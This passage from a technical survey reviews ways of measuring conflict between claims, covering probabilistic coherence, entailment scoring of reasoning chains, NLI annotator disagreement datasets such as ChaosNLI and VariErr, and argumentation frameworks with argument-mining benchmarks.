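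Tension and shortfall are different quantities. "The coin landed heads" and "The coin landed tails" contradict each other completely, but a system that gives each a probability of 0.5 has made no mistake, so the shortfall is zero. A shortfall appears only when a system is too confident in two claims that don't fit together. Overseers have no reason to worry about a model that lists two incompatible diagnoses as possibilities, so shortfall is a useful measure for them. But it misses some real tension. If A has a probability of 0.6, B has 0.3, and B given A has 0.05, the claims fit together badly, but the probabilities are consistent, so the shortfall is zero.

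Researchers have also tested whether AI systems obey other rules of probability. In *Latent Coherence* (2026), seven frontier models differed about 4.5-fold in how well they obeyed the law of total probability. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) reports that forecasts were slightly more incoherent when more rules connected the questions.

### Scoring the steps of an argument

An answer from an AI system may contain dozens of steps, each depending on earlier ones. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) scores such steps with a probabilistic entailment model, a program that takes premises and a hypothesis and returns the probability that the premises entail the hypothesis. If the premises are that Sarah put on her running shoes and stretched by the sidewalk as the sun was setting, the model might return 0.85 for the hypothesis "Sarah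 is going for an evening run".

The difficulty is that a step can follow perfectly from an earlier mistake. In one artificial example, a chain of reasoning derives the symbol SG from AZ, although no rule permits this, and then derives C6 from SG by a genuine rule. An entailment model that accepted all the earlier steps as premises gave the last step a score of 1. You and colleagues avoid this with a method called ARES, which works as follows:

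1. Take the given facts as premises.
2. Score the next step against the premises kept so far.
3. Keep that step as a premise with a probability equal to its score, so a step that scores 0.85 stays in 85% of the time.
4. Continue to the end of the chain, repeat the whole process many times, and average the scores for each step.

The improper derivation of SG scored 0, so it never became a premise, and the derivation of C6 scored 0 too.

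The number of repetitions needed is ln(2m/δ)/(2ε²), where m is the number of steps, ε is the tolerated error and δ is the chance of exceeding it. For ten steps, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, that comes to 265. The guarantee covers only sampling error, so more repetitions won't correct the score if the entailment model misjudges a step.

With GPT-4o-mini as the entailment model, ARES reached an F1 of 90% on artificial chains built to contain inherited errors, while the next best method reached 63%. On two benchmarks of more natural reasoning, ARES scored about the same as the best alternative (64.0% against 64.3% on one, and 70.8% against 69.9% on the other). You et al. note that inherited errors are less common in natural reasoning and that annotators don't always mark them.

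A low score from an entailment model also doesn't necessarily indicate conflict. A premise about Sarah's running shoes doesn't entail "Sarah lives in Philadelphia", but it isn't evidence against it either. To find a conflict, a detector would have to measure how strongly the premises entail the hypothesis's negation.

### Surprising words

Language models compute a probability for each possible next word, so they supply a measure of improbability without further training. The surprisal of a word is −log P(word | preceding text), which is high when the word is unexpected. In *Word Surprisal Correlates with Sentential Contradiction in LLMs*, Shi, Hauer and colleagues (2026) tested whether surprisal is higher when a hypothesis contradicts its premise. In a sentence naming the capital of Malta, "Valletta" had a surprisal of 0.16 and "Brasília" 18.1. After a false premise that the capital was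 Brasília, the surprisal of "Valletta" rose to 2.5. Joining the two sentences with "since" and "therefore" raised it to 12.8.

They then averaged the surprisal of the content words in each hypothesis and called the pair a contradiction if the average was above a threshold. Four small open models correctly classified 83% to 100% of the pairs about capitals, languages and software. On SNLI, where guessing would score 50%, the same models scored 62% to 64%. In another SNLI sample, 31% of the pairs were contradictions, so a program that never reported a contradiction would have scored 69%. The best model scored 71%.

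The best model did well on capitals even without seeing a premise, because it had learned which capitals are right. It could therefore succeed by detecting falsehoods rather than conflicts between two claims, which makes the results on capitals less impressive. Another model failed on negation. After "John is not in the kitchen", it gave "kitchen" one of the highest probabilities of any word to complete "John is in the", presumably because the word had just appeared.

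Surprisal measures how improbable a wording is, so two wordings of the same claim, such as "The doctor prescribed amoxicillin" and "The physician prescribed amoxicillin", can differ in surprisal. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) lists word frequency, ambiguity and familiar word combinations among the other influences on surprisal. Surprisal does correlate with contradiction, but it would be a poor detector on its own.

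### How well a belief survives other beliefs

Two claims can have the same probability without being equally secure. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that gives similar support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. The paper defines a belief's graded stability by taking the other statements the model doesn't reject and calculating the share that would leave the belief's probability above a threshold. If there are 200 such statements and 50 would push the probability below the threshold, the belief's stability is 0.75.

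The researchers estimated these probabilities with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. One probe sorted statements into true, false and neither. The threshold was the lowest probability of truth among the statements it classed as true. To see how a statement *x* affected a belief P, they gave the model the sentence "Given x, P" and probed its activations. Across 12 models, the typical average stability was 0.88 for beliefs about the locations of cities and 0.71 for beliefs about the uses of drugs. A belief's own probability explained less than half of the variation in its stability.

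They also paired beliefs of similar probability and had a simulated user dispute them three times. The model's confidence changed more for the less stable belief in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11. Confidence could rise or fall, so this is weak evidence that low stability predicts when a model will back down.

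It is also unclear how much of this is conflict. Most statements about cities have no bearing on one another, and learning where Palembang is should not make anyone doubt that Surat is in India. A belief may often drop below the threshold simply because irrelevant sentences disturb the model or the probe. High stability isn't evidence of truth either, because a model can hold a false belief firmly.

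### What "very likely" is worth

AI systems often express uncertainty in words, and a detector that works with probabilities has to turn those words into numbers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, used psychological studies to compile the probabilities people assign to 115 phrases, averaging 336 ratings per phrase. They then had models answer questions using such phrases and fitted the probabilities that best predicted which answers were right. People take "very likely" to mean about 85% and "likely" about 66%, but the fitted values for GPT-4o on science questions were 36% and 0%.

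GPT-4o surely doesn't use "likely" to mean "impossible". The fitted values describe how reliable its answers were when it used a phrase, and some are probably based on few answers. "Very likely", "can" and "reasonable to assume" all have the same value, 0.355, which would be a strange coincidence if each had plenty of data. Still, newer models also differ from people. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), whose tests include GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, found the largest difference at "possible".

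Whether two statements conflict can depend on the numbers chosen for their probability words. Suppose a model writes that Alice is very likely on penicillin and later that she is very likely on amoxicillin, when she can be on only one of them. With the human value for "very likely", the two probabilities add up to 1.71, which exceeds the maximum of 1, so the statements conflict. With GPT-4o's fitted value, they add up to 0.71, and the statements are consistent. Asking models for numbers avoids having to translate words into probabilities, but Wang and colleagues point out that models tend to give the same few round figures, such as 10% and 75%.

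### A classifier's confidence

An NLI classifier predicts annotators' labels, and annotators take the premise as given. Its confidence in a contradiction therefore doesn't measure the probability that a claim is false. For example, a classifier may be 99% confident that "Alice is allergic to penicillin" contradicts a note saying that she tolerates it. But if three in ten such notes are wrong, there is still about a 30% chance that she is allergic.

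Even as estimates of the label, these numbers may be unreliable. One requirement is calibration, which means that about 80% of the claims given a probability of 0.8 turn out to be true. Calibration is an average over many cases, so a system can be calibrated on one form of question and still give inconsistent answers when someone rephrases it. Li, He and Li (2026) tested this in *Beyond Calibration* on 160 items, each with three possible labels, such as entailment, neutral and contradiction. They asked whether each label applied and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1.

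Jev, a commercial model built to answer questions with probabilities, missed this total by 0.064 on average. Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model, missed it by 0.122 when it wrote its probabilities out. When the researchers instead used the probability that its next word would be "yes" or "no", it missed by 0.293. This last method put both answers below 0.5 in 196 of the 480 pairs of questions. In those pairs, a program that rejected every statement below 0.5 would have rejected both the statement that a label applied and its negation.

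## The view that conflict is a spread of readers' judgments

A category or a probability gives each pair of claims a single value, but some pairs don't seem to have one. One example pairs the premise "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful" with the hypothesis "Some Tourist Information offices are very unhelpful". Of 100 people who labelled this pair, 25 chose entailment, 49 neutral and 26 contradiction. All three answers are defensible, because "can be" may hint that some offices are not helpful (entailment), the premise may be general praise for all of them (contradiction), or it may imply neither (neutral). Recording only the most common label would mark the pair as neutral, although 51 of the 100 people chose a different one.

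Some researchers therefore keep all the votes and treat their spread as the answer. They use the term human label variation for disagreement among careful annotators that reflects different defensible readings and not mistakes. The usual measure of the spread is entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of readers who chose label i. It is 0 bits when everyone agrees, and log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, when the three labels are equally popular. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, gives the figure for the tourist offices, which is close to the maximum:

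H = 0.25 × 2.00 + 0.49 × 1.03 + 0.26 × 1.94 ≈ 1.51 bits

Entropy measures how much readers disagree, whether or not any of them sees a conflict. One SNLI pair, about whether a person under a parachute is falling to safety, received 50 votes for entailment and 50 for neutral. A MultiNLI pair, about whether some men admired a woman at a bar, received 56 for contradiction and 44 for neutral. The entropies are almost equal (1.00 and 0.99 bits), although only the second pair received any contradiction votes. A detector that follows this account therefore has to report the share of contradiction votes as well as the entropy.

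### Disagreement that more readers don't remove

If disagreement were only noise, more judgments would reveal a single answer with some scatter around it. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this on 496 pairs from five datasets. About 50 online workers rated each pair on a slider, and an average of 39 ratings per pair were usable. For each pair, the researchers set aside ten ratings and fitted both a single bell curve and a mixture of bell curves to the rest. Noise around one true answer should produce a single curve, while the mixture could use as many curves as the ratings seemed to need. They then checked which model better predicted the ten ratings. A mixture that had merely fitted noise would have predicted them worse than the single curve, but the mixture rarely did worse.

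One curve was enough to describe readers' judgments of most pairs, but for 20% of pairs the mixture included a second group of readers with more than a fifth of the total weight. For example, readers split over whether swatting something has to be forceful, and over whether what somebody "confesses" must be true.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, built the ChaosNLI dataset. They kept the three ordinary labels but collected 100 of them for each of 3,113 pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI. To keep out careless workers, they set an entry test of five easy pairs, which about 40% of applicants failed. They also mixed easy pairs into the real work and blocked people who got too many wrong.

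ChaosNLI can't show how common disagreement is, because it contains only pairs on which exactly three of the original five annotators agreed. In a pilot, Nie and colleagues collected 50 labels for each of 100 SNLI pairs on which all five had agreed. The average entropy of these labels was 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the SNLI pairs in ChaosNLI.

The extra labels also resolved some apparent disagreements. Three of the five original annotators had accepted that a woman wearing headphones on a bench was listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose neutral. The most common label changed for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs. Five labels are therefore too few to tell whether a three-to-two vote reflects a real division among readers or chance.

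### Why readers disagree

In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe examined 450 of ChaosNLI's MultiNLI pairs and identified ten likely sources of disagreement, grouped into three classes. The table gives the number of pairs with each source (some pairs have several) and one example per class, with the votes it received for entailment, neutral and contradiction.

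| Class | Sources and number of pairs | Example | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the sentences | Likely but uncertain inferences (165), word meanings (124), implicature (24), typos and fragments (22), presupposition (12) | Sir James nods when someone calls a thing absurd / Sir James thinks it's absurd | 63, 35, 2 |
| Gaps in the guidelines | Whether both sentences concern the same person or event (75), questions as hypotheses (15), time (12) | Nur Jahan's father served as Mughal prime minister / her husband did | 24, 45, 31 |
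| Annotators' habits | Accepting small additions (51), relying on shared words (8) | 58% of a company's beds are empty / the same, "said the report" | 97, 3, 0 |

The last example shows that a possible source of disagreement doesn't always produce any. For 18% of the pairs where the judgment depended on the meaning of a word, at least 80 of the 100 annotators agreed. Low entropy therefore doesn't prove that a pair has only one reading.

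*From Disagreement to Understanding* argues that the three classes should not get equal weight, and that ambiguity in the text is the most reliable sign that people really read it differently. For example, "John likes Mary" seems to contradict "John doesn't know Mary", but both can be true if Mary is a celebrity he admires from a distance. It also argues that disagreements about reference and time mostly come from poor instructions. Better instructions could settle them among annotators, but someone comparing two notes in an AI assistant's memory has no such instructions.

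Negation and quantifiers explain little of the disagreement in ChaosNLI, even though they change which inferences are valid. "Some dogs bark" entails "Some animals bark", but "No dogs bark" doesn't entail "No animals bark". Choi used a rule-based program to find such words, including "not", "most" and "only", in the dataset's hypotheses. The 555 hypotheses it flagged drew slightly more disagreement than the other 2,558, but the type of word explained only 3% to 4% of the variation in entropy. Twenty grammatical features together explained 5%, and they predicted which pairs would have above-median entropy with an AUROC of 61%, not far above chance.

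Even this small effect is uncertain. Choi estimates that about one in nine of the flagged hypotheses contained no such word, and the effect could be negligible if the program's mistakes coincided with high or low disagreement. The figures might also differ in a sample that included more undisputed pairs. Still, they suggest that a detector is unlikely to find the pairs readers will dispute by searching for "not" and "most".

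More information doesn't reliably settle disputes either. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that the variance of readers' ratings was 0.34 for pairs of single words, 0.41 for sentences containing those words, and 0.56 for sentences judged against a whole paragraph. Longer texts are more tiring to judge, which could account for some of the increase. However, the mixture's advantage over the single curve also grew from words to sentences, and fatigue alone shouldn't split readers into groups.

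*In the Eye of the Beholder*, a November 2026 study, had the same five people judge each of 225 SNLI hypotheses twice, first against the caption of a photograph and later against the photograph itself. With the photographs, disagreement fell for 63 pairs and rose for 85. Average entropy rose from 0.47 to 0.54 bits, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the photograph replaced the caption, the study did not purely test the effect of adding information. All the hypotheses came from pairs that SNLI labels neutral, so the results might differ for clearer contradictions.

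The annotators stayed fairly confident when they disagreed. On pairs that split three to two, their average confidence was 4.7 out of 6 with captions and 4.8 with photographs, not far below the 5.4 for unanimous pairs. If these splits came mainly from unsure annotators guessing, confidence should have been much lower. Annotators who were fairly sure of opposite answers probably understood the pair differently or applied different standards for what counts as a contradiction.

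### Separating mistakes from variation

Treating disagreement as a signal can excuse bad annotation. People misread sentences, misunderstand instructions and click the wrong label. If every label counts as somebody's reading, nobody has to correct these mistakes, and a detector trained on them will learn to report conflicts that no careful reader sees.

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, accept that such errors are common and propose a way to find them. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs from ChaosNLI and wrote a one-sentence reason for every label they chose. At least a month later, each annotator read all 1,933 reasons, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense, without seeing who had written it. A label counts as an error if none of the annotators who chose it still accept their own reason.

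In one pair, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose contradiction because the text mentions 5 or 6 cents and not $5. The same annotator later rejected this reason, so the label counts as an error. The rejection was presumably because a lowest price doesn't limit the highest one. Two of the other three annotators, however, thought the reason made sense.

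If each label is counted once per pair, 129 of the 878 were errors. Annotators withdrew a quarter of the contradiction labels but only 6% of the neutral ones, so the objection is especially strong for anyone building a contradiction detector. Removing the errors raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. Keeping only the reasons that most of the other annotators accepted raised alpha to 0.69.

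But removing the errors only reduced the average from 1.76 labels per pair to 1.50, so considerable disagreement remained among people who had reconsidered and stood by their answers. Unpopular labels are also not necessarily wrong. Weber-Genzel and colleagues found that only 35 of the 100 labels with the fewest votes in ChaosNLI were errors, so deleting them all would have removed more defensible readings than mistakes. GPT-4, which was given the written reasons, did better, with 46 errors among the 100 labels it rated lowest.

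The reasons are expensive to collect, but language models may supply them. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2026) had models both write and check reasons. Removing the errors that the models found in the training data improved a classifier more than removing the errors that people found.

VariErr's test depends on annotators changing their minds, so it misses a mistake that someone makes twice and treats a sensible reading as an error if the annotator abandons it after seeing other people's reasons. It also doesn't correct for annotators' habits in choosing labels. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, found that one of VariErr's annotators chose neutral for nearly 60% of their labels and another for 44%. Two annotators could also give the same kind of reason, that the premise doesn't mention something, and still disagree over whether the pair was neutral or a contradiction.

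*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses VariErr's two rounds to estimate these stable differences between annotators separately from the difficulty of each pair. The differences matter because a figure like "26% of readers see a conflict" describes a particular group of readers. The percentage for the same two notes might be quite different among doctors than among patients.

### Predicting the spread

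Nobody can ask 100 people about every pair of claims an AI system makes, so a detector would have to predict how people would vote. A common method is to take the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers, rescale them to add up to 1, and measure how far they are from the shares of human votes. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies this method to seven open reasoning models.

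Suppose a model assigns the tourist offices example probabilities of 0.05 for entailment, 0.90 for neutral and 0.05 for contradiction. An accuracy score would count this as correct, since neutral was the most popular label among readers. But the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, is ½(0.20 + 0.41 + 0.21) = 0.41. About 41 of the 100 readers would have to change their votes to match the model.

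Many researchers instead use the Jensen–Shannon distance. If p is the human distribution, q the model's, and m the average of the two, then:

JSD(p, q) = √(½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/mᵢ))

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical, and about 0.33 in this example. A program that gave each label a probability of one third, without reading the sentences, would have a distance of about 0.11, so it would match the readers' judgments better than the confident model does.

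Nie and colleagues found that the models of 2020 predicted the spread of human judgments poorly. On ChaosNLI's MultiNLI pairs, giving every label equal probability produced an average distance of 0.30 from the human spread, and all nine models did slightly worse. On the SNLI pairs, the models did better than equal probabilities, with distances of 0.22 to 0.24 compared with 0.38. Two separate groups of 100 people were only 0.06 to 0.07 apart on samples of the same material, so the human spread is stable enough to be a fair target. The models' accuracy also fell from around 90% on the pairs people agreed on most to around 50% on those they agreed on least.

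These models were trained on single labels, which doesn't require their uncertainty to match human disagreement. When Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested BERT, its uncertainty depended more on the dataset than on the individual pair. BERT split its probability among several labels for nearly all the pairs from PASCAL's second competition, but typically put almost all of it on one label for pairs from SNLI.

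Later models match the human votes more closely. Madaan and colleagues found that their Llama and Mistral models beat both a baseline of equal probabilities and the models of 2020, and that larger models did better than smaller ones. But the models were still much further from a group of people than two groups of people are from each other. *In the Eye of the Beholder* tested 13 models that accept images, with up to 27 billion parameters. The best had a total variation distance from the human votes of 0.19 with captions and 0.39 with photographs. The models' entropy was only weakly related to the annotators' uncertainty, measured by the entropy of their labels and by their lack of confidence. The median rank correlation across both measures was 0.24 with captions and 0.15 with photographs. A model's uncertainty is a poor guide to where people will disagree or feel unsure, at least for models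 of this size.

Researchers have started to test how well programs predict the spread of judgments. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition on learning from disagreement in which programs predict either the distribution of labels or the labels that each annotator chose, and are no longer scored against a single correct label. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), by one of the competing teams, explains the scoring for VariErr, where annotators could choose several labels for a pair. The scoring penalizes predicted distributions for their absolute differences from the human ones, averaged over the labels, and predictions for individuals for each wrong choice.

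A full distribution may still be more than a user needs. Jiang and de Marneffe point out that fact-checkers, for example, need a definite answer. They added a fourth label, "Complicated", for disputed pairs, and their classifier reached an F1 of 62% on it. This label doesn't show what the dispute is about, so they also trained a classifier to list every label that a substantial minority of readers would choose, which for ChaosNLI meant at least 20 of the 100. By that standard, the correct answer is all three labels for the tourist offices, and neutral and contradiction for the men at the bar.

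## The view that conflict is attack and support between arguments

The accounts so far all concern whether two claims are true together. Argumentation researchers instead ask whether one claim is a reason against the other, which it can be even if both are true. "Coca chewing is bad for human health" and "Chewing coca offers an energy boost" are compatible, but someone who wants to ban coca will still answer the second with the first. In *Towards a Benchmark of Natural Language Arguments*, Cabrio and Villata (2014) use this pair, from an online debate, as an example of attack without contradiction.

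Cabrio and Villata counted how often attacks are also contradictions and supports are also entailments. They collected 140 attacks and 180 supports between pairs of arguments on 19 topics from debating websites, and annotators judged each pair. Forty of the attacks were not contradictions, so even a perfect contradiction detector would miss 29% of attacks in this data. Sixty-nine of the supports were not entailments. For example, "Coca is not cocaine" supports the claim that coca in its natural state is not a narcotic, but doesn't entail it. Two annotators agreed fairly well on a sample of 100 pairs (a kappa of 0.74), although Cabrio and Villata admit that it is not always clear whether an attack is also a contradiction.

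Two claims can also contradict each other without either being an argument. If Alice takes only one drug, the March and April entries in her notes can't both be true, but the assistant didn't record either as a reason to doubt the other. Cabrio and Villata's pairs can't show how common this is, because they all come from people who were already arguing.

Unlike contradiction, attack can go in only one direction. Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, distinguish two kinds of attack using the argument that it rained because the lawn is wet. "The lawn isn't wet" is a rebuttal, because it denies something the argument claims. "The sprinkler ran overnight" is an undercut, because it accepts that the lawn is wet but removes the reason to infer rain. It may have rained as well, so the undercut contradicts neither the premise nor the conclusion, and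 an NLI classifier should label it neutral with respect to both. People who check an AI system's reasoning need to find undercuts too, since a model can report only true facts and still draw a conclusion those facts don't support.

Whether one claim attacks another also depends on the question under discussion. The claims that chewing coca poses a health risk and that it boosts energy conflict in a useful sense only in a debate about whether people should chew it. An attack detector therefore has to be given, or infer, the decision the claims bear on.

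### Which arguments survive

In 1995, the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a way to work out which arguments in a dispute a person can reasonably accept together. His abstract argumentation frameworks ignore what the arguments say and record only which ones attack which. Alice's doctor might face these three:

- A: Alice should take amoxicillin, because it treats her kind of infection.
- B: Amoxicillin isn't safe for Alice, because her file lists a penicillin allergy.
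- C: The allergy entry is wrong, because a test last month was negative.

In a simple example, argument B attacks argument A, and argument C attacks B. A set of arguments is conflict-free if none of its members attacks another, which rules out any set containing both A and B or both B and C. A set defends an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument. A conflict-free set is admissible if it defends all its members, and an admissible set is preferred if no larger admissible set contains it.

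Neither A nor B is admissible alone, because A does not counter B's attack and B does not counter C's. Nothing attacks C, so C is admissible. Since C attacks B, A can be added to give the only preferred set, {A, C}, and the doctor can prescribe amoxicillin. Without C, the only preferred set would be {B}. The outcome of the conflict between A and B therefore depends on C and cannot be determined by comparing A and B alone.

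Sometimes there is no single outcome. If Alice had a rash after taking penicillin last week, B becomes a reason to doubt the test, so B and C attack each other. The preferred sets are now {A, C} and {B}. A cautious doctor might accept only arguments that appear in every preferred set, and here there are none.

These frameworks cannot directly express support. C helps A only by attacking B. *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017) explains that this kind of defence doesn't cover every way one argument can support another, so researchers added support as a second relation. The resulting frameworks are called bipolar.

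Support creates new attacks, and researchers disagree about which ones. Suppose a fourth argument, D, is that an accredited laboratory carried out Alice's test, and D supports C. *Collective Argumentation* (2021) lists several interpretations of support, including deductive and necessary support. If support is deductive, anyone who accepts D must accept C, so an attack on C is also an attack on D. If support is necessary, C can't be accepted without D, so an attack on D is also an attack on C. Suppose someone objects that the laboratory mixed up two patients' samples. This is a good reason to reject C but not to doubt that the laboratory is accredited, so the deductive reading would be wrong here. Cabrio and Villata looked for four types of derived attack in their online debates and found all four, some more often than others.

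### Giving each argument a strength

Dung's frameworks treat all attacks as equally strong, so an attack based on a rumour defeats a conclusion as thoroughly as one based on a clinical trial. Quantitative bipolar frameworks avoid this by giving each argument a base score between 0 and 1, its strength before its supporters and attackers are considered. A rule then raises or lowers the score according to how strong they are.

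One such rule is DF-QuAD, short for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate. Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, set it out as follows:

1. Combine the strengths of all the attackers into one number, v⁻. Two strengths v₁ and v₂ combine to v₁ + v₂ − v₁v₂, and further ones join in the same way. A single attacker keeps its own strength, and v⁻ is 0 if there are none.
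2. Combine the supporters into v⁺ in the same way.
3. If the attackers are at least as strong as the supporters, lower the base score v⁰ to v⁰ − v⁰ × (v⁻ − v⁺).
4. If the supporters are stronger, raise it to v⁰ + (1 − v⁰) × (v⁺ − v⁻).

Suppose a claim with a base score of 0.5 has one attacker of strength 0.8 and one supporter of strength 0.4. The attacker is stronger by 0.4, so the claim's final strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. A second attacker of strength 0.8 would raise the combined attack strength v⁻ to 0.96 and lower the claim's final strength to 0.22.

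The rule starts with arguments that nothing attacks or supports and works towards the claim, so it preserves Dung's idea of defence. If a new argument of strength 0.5 attacks the original attacker, the attacker's strength falls from 0.8 to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. This equals the supporter's strength, so the claim returns to 0.5.

The result depends on the choice of rule. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule, Quadratic Energy, which subtracts the attackers' total strength from the supporters' total and squares the difference, so small imbalances matter less. It would put the claim with one attacker and one supporter at 0.43 instead of 0.3. Neither figure is a probability or a share of readers, and no outside fact would make either one correct.

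A final strength is also a poor measure of how much conflict surrounds a claim. Under DF-QuAD, a claim with a base score of 0.5 keeps that score if nobody has discussed it, but also if it has one attacker and one supporter, each with a strength of 0.9. Finding conflict therefore requires looking at the attackers as well as the final score. Coherence graphs also use weighted links, but they score how well a whole set of claims fits together.

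### Getting the arguments out of the text

All these calculations assume that somebody has already found the arguments and the relations between them. Argument mining is the task of extracting both from ordinary text. In relation-based argument mining, a program does this in three steps:

1. It segments the text into possible arguments, usually sentences or parts of sentences.
2. It pairs them up.
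3. It labels each pair support, attack or neither.

The number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of arguments. The longest of the three debates that Cunningham and colleagues studied contains 198 arguments. Even if each argument can respond only to earlier ones, there are 19,503 possible pairs.

The third step also requires a definition of attack. Cunningham and colleagues tell their models that an attack "directly contradicts, refutes, or undermines" its target. Under this definition, Alice's two medication entries attack each other even though neither is an argument. In *Abstract Dialectical Frameworks for Text Exploration*, Cabrio and Villata (2016) criticise the common shortcut of treating every failure of entailment as an attack. Most pairs of sentences in a debate fail to entail each other because they are about different things.

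The table lists four of the main corpora for training and testing these programs.

| Corpus | Texts | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Argument Annotated Essays | 402 student essays | Claims and premises, with support and attack between them |
| AbstRCT | Abstracts of medical trials | The same, plus "partial attack" |
| UKP | About 25,000 sentences on eight disputed topics, such as nuclear energy | For, against or no argument |
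| Args.me | Arguments from debating websites | For or against a thesis |

The last two corpora label an argument's stance on a topic or thesis, not its relation to other arguments. Two arguments against nuclear energy, one that it is too expensive and one that it is too dangerous, get the same label whether or not they are related.

### How well models label stance and attack

Large models classify stance well. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, from small Llama models to GPT-5.2, without training them for the task. GPT-5.2 had the highest average accuracy over four versions of the prompt, at 78.0% on UKP and 91.9% on Args.me. Always choosing the most common label would score about 56% and 61%. Voting among the four prompts improved most models. On UKP, it raised GPT-5.2 to 80.4% and gpt-oss-120b, which anyone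 can download, to 82.1%.

The models' most frequent mistake was to read an argument into a neutral sentence, and the topic influenced which side they chose. When gpt-oss-120b mistook neutral sentences about the death penalty for arguments, it read two-thirds of them as opposing the penalty. The models also missed implicit arguments. For example, gpt-oss-120b didn't recognise the argument in a question about why schools should force students to wear uniforms that they don't like.

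Some of these apparent mistakes may be due to wrong labels in the corpus. An annotator reread all 442 sentences about abortion on which GPT-5.2 had disagreed with the official label under one prompt, and agreed with the model on 87 of them. Correcting those labels would raise the model's accuracy on that topic from about 78% to 82%. The true figure could be lower, because the annotator didn't check the sentences on which the model and the official label agreed, and some of those labels may also be wrong.

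Relations between individual arguments are harder to classify, and attacks are the hardest. Baba and Chudziak (2026), in *From Argument Components to Graphs*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 models on 2,407 pairs from student essays, of which only 42 were attacks. In their system, a model first estimates the probability of each label. The system accepts the top label if its probability is above 0.70. Otherwise, two copies of the model each argue for one of the two most probable labels, and a stronger model decides between them.

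This system had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the three labels) of 58.5%. Its F1 for attack alone was 42.7%. Letting the models debate every pair lowered the macro F1 to 56.1%, while the stronger model alone reached 57.8%. The gain from debate could easily be luck, because the test had so few attacks and the researchers seem to have chosen the threshold on the same pairs they tested. RoBERTa-large, an older type of model that the researchers trained on the essays, had an F1 of only 16.7% on attacks. It did better than the Gemini models on unrelated pairs, which are far more common, so its overall accuracy would look respectable despite its poor results on attacks.

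### Errors that build up

In most of these tests, the model receives the arguments and only has to give a label. A monitoring tool would have to find the arguments itself, which is a serious obstacle. Pirozelli and colleagues built a system that prompts a language model to list a text's argumentative components (its claims and premises), pick the main conclusion, and then find the premises for and against it. The system repeats the last step for each premise. The table gives its F1 for finding which components are linked. The last row shows a trained system from 2022 that also had to find the components itself.

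| System | Medical abstracts (AbstRCT) | Student essays |
|---|---|---|
| New system, whole task | 20.8% | 0.4% |
| New system, with components marked by people | 51.5% | 22.9% |
| Trained system from 2022, whole task | 39.7% | 55.7% |

The near-zero score on essays understates the system's performance, because a component counted as found only if its boundaries exactly matched the annotators'. Including one extra word was enough to lose every link to it. The system did much better when people judged its graphs of 42 short arguments from a textbook. It found the right conclusion 92.5% of the time, and 80.6% of the relations that could be scored were correct. But the essays are longer, and the system's score on them remained low even when people had marked the components, so boundary errors don't fully explain the low score.

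*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in a much broader test, which combined 33 datasets into 46 tasks and tried 11 models. The best model, GPT-4.1, averaged an F1 of 59.7% on the 16 argument-mining tasks when the prompt included four worked examples. No model scored above 27.0% on one task that required splitting online discussions into arguments, even after training on that task. GPT-4.1 is well behind the best current models, so these scores show which tasks are harder rather than what is possible now.

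### Do models learn arguments or datasets?

A high score on one corpus may not carry over to another. Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025), in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, tested this with 17 datasets of sentences that people had labelled as arguments or not. They trained four BERT-type models on each dataset and tested them on all the others. The best models averaged a macro F1 of 79% on the datasets they had trained on. On other datasets, 97% of the results fell below this average, and 62% were under 65%.

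They then removed punctuation and function words, including "because", "against" and "therefore". This deleted about half of each sentence and most of the words that signal reasoning. If the models had learned to recognise arguments, their scores should have dropped sharply. But on unfamiliar datasets, the average scores of the three standard models fell by at most two percentage points. A fourth model, whose earlier training had focused on the structure of arguments, lost five points. As the paper's subtitle says, the models "learn datasets, not arguments", apparently by relying on topic words.

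Models do worse on unfamiliar datasets partly because the datasets define arguments differently. Even a model that has learned one definition perfectly will score lower on a dataset that uses another. In one dataset, arguments were selected by searching for five expressions, including "so", "if" and "but". The best model scored 96% on this dataset after training on it, but no more than 57% after training on the other 16. Training on many datasets together did improve average results on unfamiliar ones.

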